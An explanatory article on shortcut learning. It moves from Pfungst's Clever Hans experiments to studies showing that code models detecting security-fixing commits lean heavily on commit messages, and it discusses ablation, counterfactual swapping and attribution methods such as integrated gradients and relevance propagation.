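# Shortcut learning from commit messages in code classifiers, and what it implies for safety classifiers and reward models

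## The horse, the shortcut and the security fix

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a trained system to solve its task with a rule that works on familiar data and fails elsewhere. Software security may offer a recent example. Developers who fix a security flaw record the change with a short note, and several research groups have trained language models to distinguish these fixes from ordinary changes. The models do well when their input includes the note and much worse when it contains only the changed code. *Code-Centric Detection of Vulnerability-Fixing Commits* (Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Lübeck, confirmed this at a larger scale than earlier work. The study exists in two versions whose numbers differ. The earlier version reports more than 180 experiments, and the later one reports 270 trained models.

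Researchers often compare such results to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed able to do arithmetic. The comparison is useful because the horse's investigators ran controlled experiments, and we can judge the newer case by the same standard of proof.

### The Clever Hans experiments

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, who taught him for about four years with wooden pins, a counting frame and charts of letters and numbers. The horse answered by tapping his right forefoot. When someone asked him for two fifths plus a half, he tapped nine and then ten. He also appeared to read German, tell the time and pick out the wrong note in a chord. Von Osten charged no admission, and Hans answered strangers even when his master was away, so a circus trick seemed unlikely.

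On 12 September 1904, thirteen men signed a report on the horse. They included a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. They had set out to determine only whether the questioner helped the horse on purpose. They had watched von Osten with a different observer assigned to each part of his body, and nobody saw a signal. The report ruled out tricks and unintentional signs of the familiar kinds, and recommended a serious investigation. Many readers took it to mean that Hans could think.

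Stumpf and two colleagues carried out that investigation between 13 October and 29 November 1904. His colleague Oskar Pfungst conducted the experiments and described them in a book published in German in 1907 and in English, as *Clever Hans*, in 1911 (Pfungst, 1911). Pfungst began by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. He showed the horse numeral cards, held so that no person present could see the number. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Pfungst mixed these trials with others in which the questioner knew the answer, to rule out tiredness or sulking as the cause of the horse's failures.

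He then used large blinders to vary whether Hans could see the questioner, who stood out of view in some trials and stepped forward into view in others. Hans wore the blinders in every trial of this series, so their discomfort could not account for the difference in results.

| Test | Condition | Trials | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals on cards | Questioner knew the number | 42 | 98% |
| Numerals on cards | Nobody present knew it | 49 | 8% |
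| Sums of two whispered numbers | Questioners knew the total | 31 | 29 trials |
| Sums of two whispered numbers | Neither questioner knew it | 31 | 3 trials |
| Large blinders | Horse saw the questioner | 56 | 89% |
| Large blinders | Horse did not see the questioner | 35 | 6% |
| Large blinders | Observers could not tell | 11 | 18% |

The results were this clear only because Pfungst had learned to remove the information completely. An earlier pair of blinders was too small, and in 39 of 108 trials he could not tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. Hans got 72% of those doubtful trials right. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which gave Hans a score of a little over half and would suggest that he did not need to see anyone to answer. Hans could also get information from people other than the questioner. He gave the correct weekday for 4 of 14 dates that the questioner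 had not worked out, and his keeper, who was standing by, knew those four.

The tests with blinders showed that Hans depended on something he saw. To find out what, Pfungst watched the questioners. After posing a problem, they leaned forward slightly to look at the hoof, which started the tapping. When the count reached the number they expected, they gave a tiny upward jerk of the head, which stopped it. Pfungst then made these movements deliberately. He asked for the sum of three and four but did not move until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped fourteen times. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results. They are the strongest evidence in the book because the cue and the right answer differed, and Hans followed the cue.

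Nobody had meant to teach him this. In Pfungst's reconstruction, von Osten rewarded correct answers with bread and carrots, while the pins, counting balls and spoken words changed from one exercise to the next. Only the teacher's involuntary movement at the right moment stayed constant, so a horse that attended to it earned the reward every time.

### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, list the Clever Hans effect among several older names for one phenomenon, and they give that phenomenon a definition. They treat any trained model as a decision rule, that is, a mapping from inputs to outputs, and sort the possible rules by how far each one succeeds:

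1. Many rules fail even on the training data.
2. Some fit the training data but fail on new examples of the same kind. This is overfitting.
3. Some also succeed on new examples of the same kind but fail on data that differ systematically from the training data. These are the shortcuts.
4. The intended solution succeeds on all of these.

Researchers usually shuffle a dataset and set part of it aside for testing, so the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Statisticians call such a test set independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Data from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (o.o.d.).

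Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers removed the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes. At least three rules would have solved the original task: judging by shape, judging by position, and counting white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three give the right answers on pictures with the original layout, so testing on those pictures could not have shown which rule the network had learned.

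The same thing happens with data that nobody built as a demonstration. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had become very good at identifying the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had higher rates than others.

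A cue is any feature of the input that predicts the label, whether or not it is relevant to the task. The star's position and shape are both cues. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a cue and fails when that cue stops predicting the label. A model can therefore rely heavily on a cue without having learned a shortcut, if the cue predicts the label wherever people use the model. Von Osten's exhibitions were i.i.d. tests because the questioner almost always knew the answer. Pfungst ran an o.o.d. test by using questioners who didn't know it.

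Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the definition, which is that the intended solution depends on the people who set the task. That solution is clear for stars and moons, or for a horse doing sums, but less obvious for security fixes.

### Commits, messages and silent fixes

Programmers keep the history of a software project as a sequence of commits. Each commit records one change and contains a diff and a commit message. The diff lists the lines of code that the programmer deleted and added, usually with a few unchanged lines around them. The commit message briefly describes the change in ordinary language.

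Loose and colleagues include an example from FFmpeg, a widely used open-source package for handling audio and video. The programmer Niedermayer added two lines to one file and deleted one, with the commit message "smoothstreamingenc: Fix a memory leak on errors". The first word is the name of the component. The changed function can set aside a temporary block of memory, and it later requests a second block. If the second request failed, the old code exited the function with a `return` without releasing the first block. Niedermayer replaced the `return` with `goto fail`, which jumps to a new `fail:` label just above the existing lines that release the memory.

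In the dataset that Loose and colleagues used, this commit is labeled a vulnerability-fixing commit, or security fix: a commit that repairs a security flaw. A memory leak can be a security flaw if, for example, an outsider can trigger it repeatedly until the program runs out of memory. But neither the message nor the diff mentions an attacker. To tell from the code alone that the change matters for security, a reader has to work out what would happen if the memory weren't released, and probably also has to know how people run FFmpeg.

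Security fixes need to be identified quickly because they are public before any warning is issued. Anyone can read a fix to an open-source project on the day it appears, including an attacker who wants to learn what the flaw was. Most organisations that build on the software wait for a security advisory, a public notice in a catalogue such as the US National Vulnerability Database. A 2023 study by Imtiaz, Khanom and Williams found that advisories appear a median of 25 days after the patch is released. Some fixes never get an advisory. People cannot check every commit in every package a company uses, so researchers have tried to automate the work.

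A silent fix is a security fix whose message does not mention security. Loose and colleagues instead use the term for patches that never receive a public advisory. The two groups overlap, but a developer can openly describe a flaw in the message even if no advisory ever covers it. An automatic detector would be most valuable for silent fixes, since a person skimming the messages would miss them, but a detector that depends on the message is also most likely to fail on them. The FFmpeg commit is a mild case because its message leaves out the word "security" but includes "memory leak", which is a fair hint to anyone who programs in C.

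### How researchers train and score a detector

The detectors start as language models already trained on large amounts of code or text. Researchers then fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller set of labelled examples, here commits marked as security fixes or as other changes. They add a small output layer that turns the model's internal representation of a commit into a score, and adjust the model's weights until security fixes get high scores. In their earlier version, Loose and colleagues fine-tuned models of 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained on 60% of the commits, used another 20% to choose the best state of each model, and tested on the last 20%.

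To turn scores into decisions one needs a threshold, and the detector flags every commit above it. Precision is the share of flagged commits that really are security fixes. Recall is the share of all security fixes that the detector flags. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. Suppose a test set holds 100 security fixes and 1,000 other commits, and a detector flags 120 commits, 80 of them correctly. Precision is 0.67, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.73, which looks respectable.

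The false positive rate is the share of ordinary commits that the detector flags by mistake, in this example 40 out of 1,000, or 4%. In actual use, ordinary commits vastly outnumber security fixes. At this rate, a team that screened 100,000 ordinary commits would have 4,000 false alarms to examine. Loose and colleagues therefore also report a strict miss rate. They raise the threshold until the detector flags at most 0.5% of ordinary commits, then count the share of security fixes it fails to flag. (They call this PD-S, and adapted it from a score that Ding and colleagues devised for vulnerability detection.) A lower rate is better. In the invented example, the limit allows five false alarms. If only 30 of the 100 fixes still score above the raised threshold, the strict miss rate is 0.70, for the same detector whose F1 was 0.73.

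### Classifiers that judge AI systems

AI developers rely on several kinds of model that, like the commit detectors, learn from labelled or rated examples. A guard model is a classifier that labels prompts to an AI system, or the system's responses, as harmful or harmless, often so that the developer can block the harmful ones. A probe is a small classifier that does a similar job using a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. A reward model learns from human or machine judgements to score responses, and developers use the scores to train another model or to choose among its outputs. A model trained on these scores learns to produce whatever scores well, so it can pick up the reward model's errors.

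With all three, as with the commit detectors, a good result on held-out examples does not show which cue produced it. Whether the comparison goes further depends on how one interprets the detectors' results. A commit message differs from a jerk of the head in at least one way, because developers write it to describe the change, and an honest message is real evidence of what the change does. Does shortcut learning, as Geirhos and colleagues define it, explain why the detectors do so much worse without the message? And under what conditions does the same diagnosis hold for guard models, probes and reward models?

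## How much of the prediction the commit message carries

Input ablation measures how much a model depends on part of its input by removing that part and seeing how far performance falls. Loose and colleagues applied it to commits by training full-commit models on the message and the diff, message-only models on just the message, and code-only models on just the diff. They tested each model on the same kind of input it was trained on.

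### The Lübeck ablation

Loose and colleagues wrote software that merges 20 collections of labelled security fixes, which research groups had built using different formats and labelling methods. The software combines repeated entries for the same commit, drops commits with conflicting labels, and removes copies from mirrors of the same project. In the earlier version of the study, the ablation uses 88,687 C and C++ commits, 32% of them security fixes. The commits come from 1,341 projects, but 35 of those projects supply three quarters of them.

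The ablation used two models, CodeBERT (125 million parameters) and CodeT5-Large (770 million). Both read at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so Loose and colleagues shortened long diffs, starting with the unchanged lines farthest from an edit. They prepared four inputs: the full commit, the message, the diff with the programmers' comments, and the diff without them. Comments are written in ordinary language and might reveal the same information as the message.

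They also divided the data in several ways. A random split scatters each project's commits over training and test sets. A split by date trains on older commits and tests on newer ones. A project-separated split keeps all commits of related projects on one side, so the model faces unfamiliar projects in the test. The earlier version gives these results for CodeBERT, with averages over three training runs for the random and project-separated splits:

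| Input | Random: F1 | Random: strict miss rate | By date: F1 | By date: strict miss rate | Project-separated: F1 | Project-separated: strict miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full commit | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Message only | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Code with comments | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Code without comments | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 |

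On the random split, removing the message lowers F1 by about a quarter and more than doubles the strict miss rate, while removing the code lowers F1 by only 0.02. Removing code comments makes little difference. CodeT5-Large, which has six times as many parameters, shows nearly the same pattern, with F1 of 0.88 for the full commit, 0.87 for the message alone and 0.64 for the code without comments.

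The code-only score is also weaker than it looks. Fixes make up 32% of the data, so a detector that flagged every commit would have a precision of 0.32, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.48. Over that baseline, the full-commit model gains 0.40 in F1, the message-only model 0.38 and the code-only model 0.16. The message-only and code-only gains add up to more than the full-commit gain, so the message and the code must provide some of the same information. Because of this overlap, no single percentage of the prediction can be attributed to the message.

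A model needs little understanding of language to use these messages. The later version of the study adds a word-count baseline, a classifier that uses only weighted word frequencies. It reaches an F1 of 0.79 on messages alone, well above what CodeBERT gets from the code on any split in the earlier version.

### What the scores mean for someone screening commits

Suppose a company screens 100,000 commits, of which 1,000 are security fixes. A false positive limit of 0.5% allows 495 false alarms among the 99,000 ordinary commits. Given CodeBERT's strict miss rates on the random split in the earlier version, the full-commit model would catch 610 fixes, the message-only model 530 and the code-only model 150. The full-commit model's alerts would therefore include somewhat more fixes than false alarms, while the code-only model's would include more than three false alarms for every fix.

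The full-commit model finds 80 more fixes than the message-only model, a difference that also shows up in the strict miss rate but barely in F1. So the diff adds some useful information beyond the message, at least for projects in the model's training data.

In unfamiliar projects, even that advantage disappears. At the project-separated miss rates, the full-commit model would catch 310 fixes, the message-only model 330 and the code-only model about 10. CodeT5-Large does worse when it sees the diff as well as the message. Its strict miss rate on unfamiliar projects is 0.82 with the full commit and 0.62 with the message alone. It may be learning the coding habits of particular projects, which then mislead it on others.

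The example also assumes that future messages will be as helpful as those in the training data, which may be optimistic. *On the Informativeness of Security Commit Messages* (2026) covers 50,673 security commit messages from 1999 to 2025 and finds that they are getting less informative.

### Earlier ablations

*SPI* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2021) detects security fixes by averaging the outputs of two neural networks, one for the commit message and one for the changed code. It used 40,523 commits from Linux, FFmpeg, the emulator Qemu and the network analyser Wireshark, about half of them security fixes. On all four projects combined, the message network had an F1 of 0.877, the code network 0.679, and the two together 0.879.

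Averaging helped more when Zhou and colleagues trained and tested on a single project, raising F1 above the message network's score by between 0.035 (FFmpeg) and 0.112 (Qemu). When they trained on three projects and tested on the fourth, the gain was about 0.005 at most. This resembles the Lübeck result, in which the diff helps only in familiar projects. The tiny gain on the combined data fits this pattern less well, because the training and test commits there also came from the same projects. Zhou and colleagues offer another reason for the message network's success, which is that their labels came mainly from people reading the messages.

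In *CompVPD*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to improve detection by giving the model better-chosen code. They developed one method to cut irrelevant code and another to select useful lines around each change. Their test set was much closer to real conditions, with 246 security fixes among 71,135 other Java commits, all from projects outside the training set. Leaving out the commit message lowered F1 by 19%, more than leaving out either the first method (5%) or the second (9%). These are probably percentage points, since the paper uses the percent sign that way for other comparisons.

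Messages can also be enough for other kinds of classification. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), language models sorted commits by purpose. They agreed with human labels about as well from the message alone as with the diff, with a kappa of 0.68 to 0.74. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) But Levin and Yehudai had earlier found that other classifiers performed much worse across projects without the code change. How well the message works alone therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the commits.

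### Sufficiency and reliance

The Lübeck ablation supports the claim that the messages in this dataset contain nearly all the information a model needs to match the full-commit F1. The ablation alone cannot establish that the full-commit model relies on the message and ignores the code, because the message-only model was trained separately. Loose and colleagues come close to that conclusion in the earlier version, where they take the ablation to indicate that models "primarily exploit the textual signal". They also support this view with an attribution analysis, which is a separate kind of evidence.

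Suppose one full-commit model uses only the message and another weighs the message and the code equally. If the message and the code usually agree, both models can score 0.88, while a model given only the message can score 0.86. The two full-commit models differ when the message and the code suggest different labels, as in a silent fix.

SPI is a real example of the second kind. Its final score is the plain average of its two networks' outputs, so any change in the code network's output changes the score. But on the combined data, the message network alone does almost exactly as well as the full detector, so the message is sufficient there even though the detector still relies on the code.

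Zhou and colleagues tried SPI on four security fixes whose messages did not reveal their purpose. It correctly flagged three that the message network had missed. This shows that the code network could change SPI's prediction, but it is weak evidence that the network recognised the repairs. On the combined data, the code network had a recall of 0.87 and a precision of 0.56. Since fixes made up half the data, it must have flagged nearly four in five commits, and at that rate it would usually flag at least three of four fixes even without recognising them.

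The full-commit models in the Lübeck results also seem to be influenced by the diff. If they ignored it, they should perform like the message-only models. But in the earlier version, CodeBERT's strict miss rates on the random split differ by 0.08 between the full-commit and message-only models, with standard deviations of only 0.01 and 0.02 over three runs. CodeT5-Large shows a larger difference in the opposite direction on unfamiliar projects. Something in the diffs apparently helped one model and hurt the other. It may not have been the repair itself, since a diff also contains file names that can identify the project.

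### The same problem in language inference

Researchers who study language inference had this argument several years earlier. In that task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In 2018, Gururangan et al. and Poliak et al. separately trained models on the hypothesis alone. The models did well even though the task makes no sense without the premise. On SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, Poliak et al.'s model was 35 percentage points more accurate than always choosing the most common label.

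This happened because the crowd workers, who were shown a premise and wrote a hypothesis for each label, fell into habits, such as often using "no", "sleeping" and "cat" in contradictions. A model that sees only part of the input is now called a partial-input baseline, and the message-only commit model is one. However, a hypothesis alone is not enough to determine whether it follows from an unseen premise, so a high score reveals a flaw in the dataset, whereas an honest commit message is real evidence about the code change.

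Many researchers took the strong baselines to mean that models trained on both sentences were also using the shortcut. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* by training RoBERTa, a widely used language model, with and without the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI was 0.91 with both sentences and 0.70 with the hypothesis alone, so the model trained on both could have ignored the premise on many examples and still answered correctly.

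They then picked examples that a partial-input model or a simple word-based model had answered correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed. In one example, the hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise she walked the ox in a green field, which made the hypothesis false. In the new premise the ox carried her through the Sahara, which made it true. A model that looked only at the hypothesis would repeat its old answer and get the edited example wrong.

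The model given both sentences usually changed its answer correctly. Across 300 edited SNLI examples, its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six possible changes of label, but only 42% for the change from an open question to an implied conclusion. On another 300 examples from a related task, its accuracy was 75% and 76%. So a model trained on data that allowed a shortcut still mostly used the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs" because a high score shows that a full-input model could be ignoring the rest of the input, but doesn't show whether it is.

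A low score can also mislead. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber warned in *Misleading Failures of Partial-Input Baselines* (2019) that a dataset may contain shortcuts even if models fail on each part of the input separately, because the useful pattern may lie in a combination of parts. Suppose that developers in one project write "sanity check" only for security fixes, while those in another write it only for routine changes. Neither the phrase nor a file name that identifies the project predicts anything alone, but a model that sees both can get every such commit right without understanding any code. The weak code-only scores therefore don't rule out that the diff helps a full-commit model take a shortcut.

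### Testing a model without retraining it

Finding out what a full-commit model relies on requires keeping the model fixed and changing its input. The simplest change is to leave the message blank. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) explain why the result is hard to interpret in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. A model that has always seen two parts may behave strangely when one is missing, so a changed answer may reflect the unfamiliar format more than the missing information.

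Elazar and colleagues instead replace part of the input with the corresponding part of another example. In language inference, they keep the hypothesis and attach a randomly chosen premise. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so a model that uses the premise should stop predicting that one implies or contradicts the other. The researchers count how often the prediction changes this way, using five random replacements per example. When they checked 50 swapped examples from each of ten datasets by hand, the expected change of answer was correct in 92% to 100% of cases.

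Models often used the whole input even when the data offered a shortcut, although this varied by dataset. Test scores can be a poor guide to which parts of the input a model relies on. For example, adding worked examples to GPT-3's prompt raised its accuracy but made its predictions less sensitive to the part of the input that the researchers swapped.

The test is even simpler for commits, because changing the message does not change what the code does. A researcher could keep the diff of the FFmpeg memory-leak fix and attach the message of an ordinary commit that renames a variable. The diff still fixes the leak, so the correct label stays the same. The researcher would also attach the fix's original message to an ordinary diff. A model that relies on the message will follow it both times, as Hans followed Pfungst's head when it moved at the wrong moment, while a model that relies on the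 code will give the same answers as before.

Swapped messages can also look odd, for instance when they name functions that don't occur in the diff. Choosing replacements from the same part of the same project would make this less likely. Swapping messages between two security fixes would be a useful control. If the scores fall there too, the mismatch between message and diff is probably the cause.

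Nobody seems to have published a swapping or blanking test of this kind for a security-fix detector. The closest experiment was on a different task. In *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits*, Koh, Walkinshaw and Shin (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.6-27B to recognise seven kinds of change, such as new features, bug fixes and documentation. They made artificial commits by joining one to five real ones, and used 1,400 for training and 350 for testing. They tested the same fine-tuned model with and without the commit messages.

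The fine-tuned model's error rate, the share of the seven yes-or-no labels that it got wrong, was 0.10 with the message and 0.15 without it. Answering "no" to everything would have given an error rate of about 0.43, so the model could clearly infer a good deal from the diff. The version without fine-tuning depended less on the message, with an error rate of 0.19 with it and 0.21 without it. Fine-tuning increased the effect of removing the message, though some of that increase may come from the unfamiliar input, as Elazar and colleagues warn. Fine-tuning also improved the model's use of code, since the fine-tuned model made fewer errors without a message than the original model made with one.

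## What attribution methods can show

An attribution method assigns each part of a single input a share of a trained model's output. For a commit, the parts are the tokens of the message and the diff. Unlike retraining on part of the input, these methods can examine a full-commit model directly, without training a second model. Researchers usually display the shares as a heatmap, with the strongest colours on the words or pixels that have the largest shares.

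Layer-wise relevance propagation led to the best-known discovery of a Clever Hans classifier, and Loose and colleagues used integrated gradients to study commits. Both methods divide a known total among the parts of the input, but the model wouldn't necessarily do worse without the parts that get the largest shares.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by learned weights, adds them up and passes on the result, usually after a simple transformation. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output. It treats the output score as a quantity of relevance and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to how much each one contributed. It repeats this division layer by layer until it reaches the input. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019),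 in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the rule as:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) × R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j, z_ij is how much a lower neuron i contributed to j, and R_i is the total relevance that i receives from the neurons above it.

Suppose a network gives a picture a score of 8 for "horse", and two neurons, A and B, contributed 6 and 2 to that score. Those contributions are their relevance. Two pixels feed neuron A, and the left pixel contributed twice as much as the right one, so the left receives 4 of A's relevance and the right receives 2. Only the right pixel feeds neuron B, so it also receives all of B's 2. Each pixel ends up with 4, and the total is still 8.

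Under the conservation rule, the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the model's output. Researchers can therefore add up the relevance of the pixels in one region, such as a corner of the picture, and compare it with the total for the rest.

But many other divisions would also add up to 8. Contributions can be negative, and the sum in the denominator can come close to zero, so researchers have devised several variants of the rule. Lapuschkin and colleagues used one variant for a deep network and others for an older type of classifier. One of those for the older classifier spreads relevance evenly over a patch of pixels, which makes the heatmaps coarser. A heatmap therefore depends partly on the choice of rule.

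### The watermark on the horse pictures

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared these two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs covering 20 object classes. The deep network had already been trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The older design, a Fisher vector classifier, computes a statistical summary of small image patches and passes it to a linear classifier.

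The deep network was better overall, with a mean average precision of 72% against 60% for the other classifier. (Average precision measures how consistently a classifier ranks pictures of a class above other pictures.) On horses, the two were almost level, at 81.60% and 80.45%. From these scores alone, a reader would have concluded that both could recognise horses.

In the deep network's heatmaps, most of the relevance fell on the horse and its rider, while in the Fisher vector classifier's it often fell on the lower left corner, where some pictures had a copyright watermark. The researchers checked the data and found similar watermarks on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Nobody had noticed them, although many groups had used the benchmark for years.

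They then removed the watermark from a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added the watermark to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmaps, for the same reason that Pfungst's deliberate head movements were stronger evidence than his observations of the questioners. The heatmaps were useful for choosing what to edit.

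A watermark on a fifth of the pictures can't account for an average precision of 80%, so the classifier must have used other cues as well. To find them, Lapuschkin and colleagues computed a heatmap for every horse picture, shrank the heatmaps to the same size and measured how similar each was to the others. They then used spectral clustering to group similar heatmaps and estimate how many distinct groups there were, so that a person needed to look at only a few examples from each. There were four groups. In one, the relevance fell on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. The remaining two centred on the watermark, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones.

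Clustering also exposed a shortcut in the deep network. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded them by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes, this usually produced a strip of plain blue sky, which the network had learned to use. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the heatmaps by eye. They confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

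### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method compares the actual input with a baseline, which is an input that is meant to contain no information, such as a black picture. It moves from the baseline to the actual input in a straight line. At each point it computes the gradient for every feature, which is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. A feature's share is its average gradient along the line, multiplied by the total change in the feature:

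IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here f is the model, x is the actual input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging over a fixed number of steps. The shares add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's outputs for the actual input and the baseline. This property, called completeness, resembles the conservation rule, except that the shares add up to a change in the output rather than the whole output.

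A toy detector shows how integrated gradients works. Let m be 1 if the commit message contains a security cue and 0 otherwise, and let c be 1 if the code contains a sign of a repair and 0 otherwise. The detector's output is σ(3m + c − 2), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The output is σ(2), or 0.88, when both cues are present and σ(−2), or 0.12, when neither is. Integrated gradients divides the difference of 0.76 between the two cues.

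On the straight line from the baseline, m and c both equal α, so the output is σ(4α − 2). The average slope of σ along this line is the change in output, 0.76, divided by 4, or 0.19. Multiplying this slope by each weight gives an attribution of 0.57 for the message cue, which has a weight of 3, and 0.19 for the code signal, which has a weight of 1. The averaging matters because σ is nearly flat at the actual input. Using only the gradients there would give 0.31 and 0.10, leaving almost half the change unexplained.

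Removing each cue from the same detector gives similar results. The output drops by 0.61 without the message cue and by 0.15 without the code signal. But the two methods don't always agree. Suppose another detector has the output m + c − mc, which equals 1 if either cue is present. When both are present, removing just one changes nothing, which suggests that neither matters, yet integrated gradients gives each cue 0.5. Both results are correct, because the removal test measures how much the output depends on one cue when the other is still present, while integrated gradients divides the whole output between the cues.

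The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose that, for the earlier detector in which the message has a weight of 3, the baseline keeps the message cue and removes only the code signal. The message's share is then zero, because the message is the same in the baseline and the input, and the code gets 0.15.

A more serious problem arises with a silent fix, whose message has no security cue, so m is 0 and c is 1. The detector outputs 0.27, below the threshold of 0.5, and misses the fix. Measured from the original baseline, all of the 0.15 increase is attributed to the code and none to the message. Someone who saw only this heatmap might conclude that the detector works from the code, when it missed the fix because it depends so heavily on the message. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) warns that, for images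 too, a heatmap can look reassuring simply because the input doesn't contain the misleading cue.

### Attribution in the Lübeck study

In the earlier version of their study, from May 2026, Loose and colleagues applied integrated gradients to their own detectors. They used a baseline of padding tokens, the filler that brings short inputs up to a standard length, and took 50 steps from it to the commit. A language model represents each token as a list of hundreds of numbers, and integrated gradients assigns an attribution to each number. They combined each token's attributions into one score using the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares.

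The commit message received the largest share of the attribution, and it dominated more for security fixes than for ordinary commits. This agrees with the retraining experiments and also suggests that the full-commit model's output was especially sensitive to the message.

Loose and colleagues also looked at models trained without messages. In these, the highest scores went to the file headers, the lines in a diff that name the changed files. Headers could provide a shortcut because a file name can reveal which project a commit belongs to, and some projects have a much higher proportion of security fixes in the data than others. But when they retrained the models without headers, performance did not suffer, which suggests that the models had not been relying on them.

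This has at least two possible explanations. The original models may have used the headers, while the retrained ones got the same information from somewhere else, such as function names or a project's coding style. The toy detector, similarly, needs only one of its two cues. Or the scores may have overstated how much the headers mattered.

The L2 norm could exaggerate a token's importance, because squaring removes the signs of its shares. If a header token has only two numbers, with shares of +0.3 and −0.3, its net contribution is zero but its L2 norm is 0.42. A token from a changed line with shares of +0.2 and +0.1 has a net contribution of 0.3 but an L2 norm of 0.22, so the header token would look almost twice as important despite contributing nothing overall. It is unknown whether this happened in the Lübeck models. Swapping the headers between commits, without retraining, would help to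 settle it.

The result for messages is more secure than the result for headers because retraining without the message did lower performance sharply, which agrees with the attribution result. The headers show that a large attribution share alone would have been weak evidence.

The later version, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026), is more cautious. Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues base their conclusion about messages on the retraining experiments and use integrated gradients for the narrower question of whether a model uses extra code around a change. They analysed 500 commits, half of them security fixes, with Qwen3-Coder-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on code alone. The changed lines received no larger share of the attribution than the surrounding code or the file headers, and adding relevant context did not alter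 this. They describe attribution as a measure of "input sensitivity rather than causal reliance" and treat it only as "a supporting diagnostic".

To compare these categories, they averaged the highest-scoring 5% of tokens in each one. Because the categories differ in length, any comparison requires a choice like this, and the choice can decide which category appears more important. Suppose a message has 10 tokens that score 0.03 each, and the diff has 300 tokens that score 0.002 each. The diff then has two thirds of the total score, but the average message token scores 15 times as high as the average diff token, so either part could be called more important.

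The later version also includes a heatmap of the FFmpeg memory-leak fix, which the detector correctly flagged with 88% confidence. The colours show absolute values, so a reader can see which tokens had a strong effect but not whether they raised or lowered the detector's confidence.

### Tests with planted shortcuts

The watermark case shows that heatmaps can uncover a shortcut, but one success isn't enough to estimate how many they miss. To measure that, researchers plant a cue in the training data, check that the model has learned it, and see whether the attribution method finds it.

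Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, tested the clustering of heatmaps on shortcuts they had planted in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made ten versions of the collection, in each colouring 20% of the pictures of one digit and leaving all the others white. They trained a network on each version, then coloured every picture in a separate validation set. A network that had learned the colour as a shortcut would tend to answer with the digit that had been coloured in training, whatever the picture showed.

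For six of the ten digits, the heatmaps of coloured and white pictures separated clearly. For 8, the network often mistook other coloured digits for an 8, so it had learned the shortcut, but the clustering missed it. Clustering also found nothing for 2 and 4, but those networks had barely learned the colour, so there may have been little to find.

Anders and colleagues then ranked the 1,000 classes of ImageNet by how distinctly their heatmaps clustered. They checked the 20 highest-ranked classes, the 20 lowest and 63 others by hand for cues they judged suspicious. A high rank was a very good sign of such a cue. Pictures of garbage trucks, for example, included a group with the same watermark. But some of the lowest-ranked classes also had suspicious cues, so a low rank could not rule them out.

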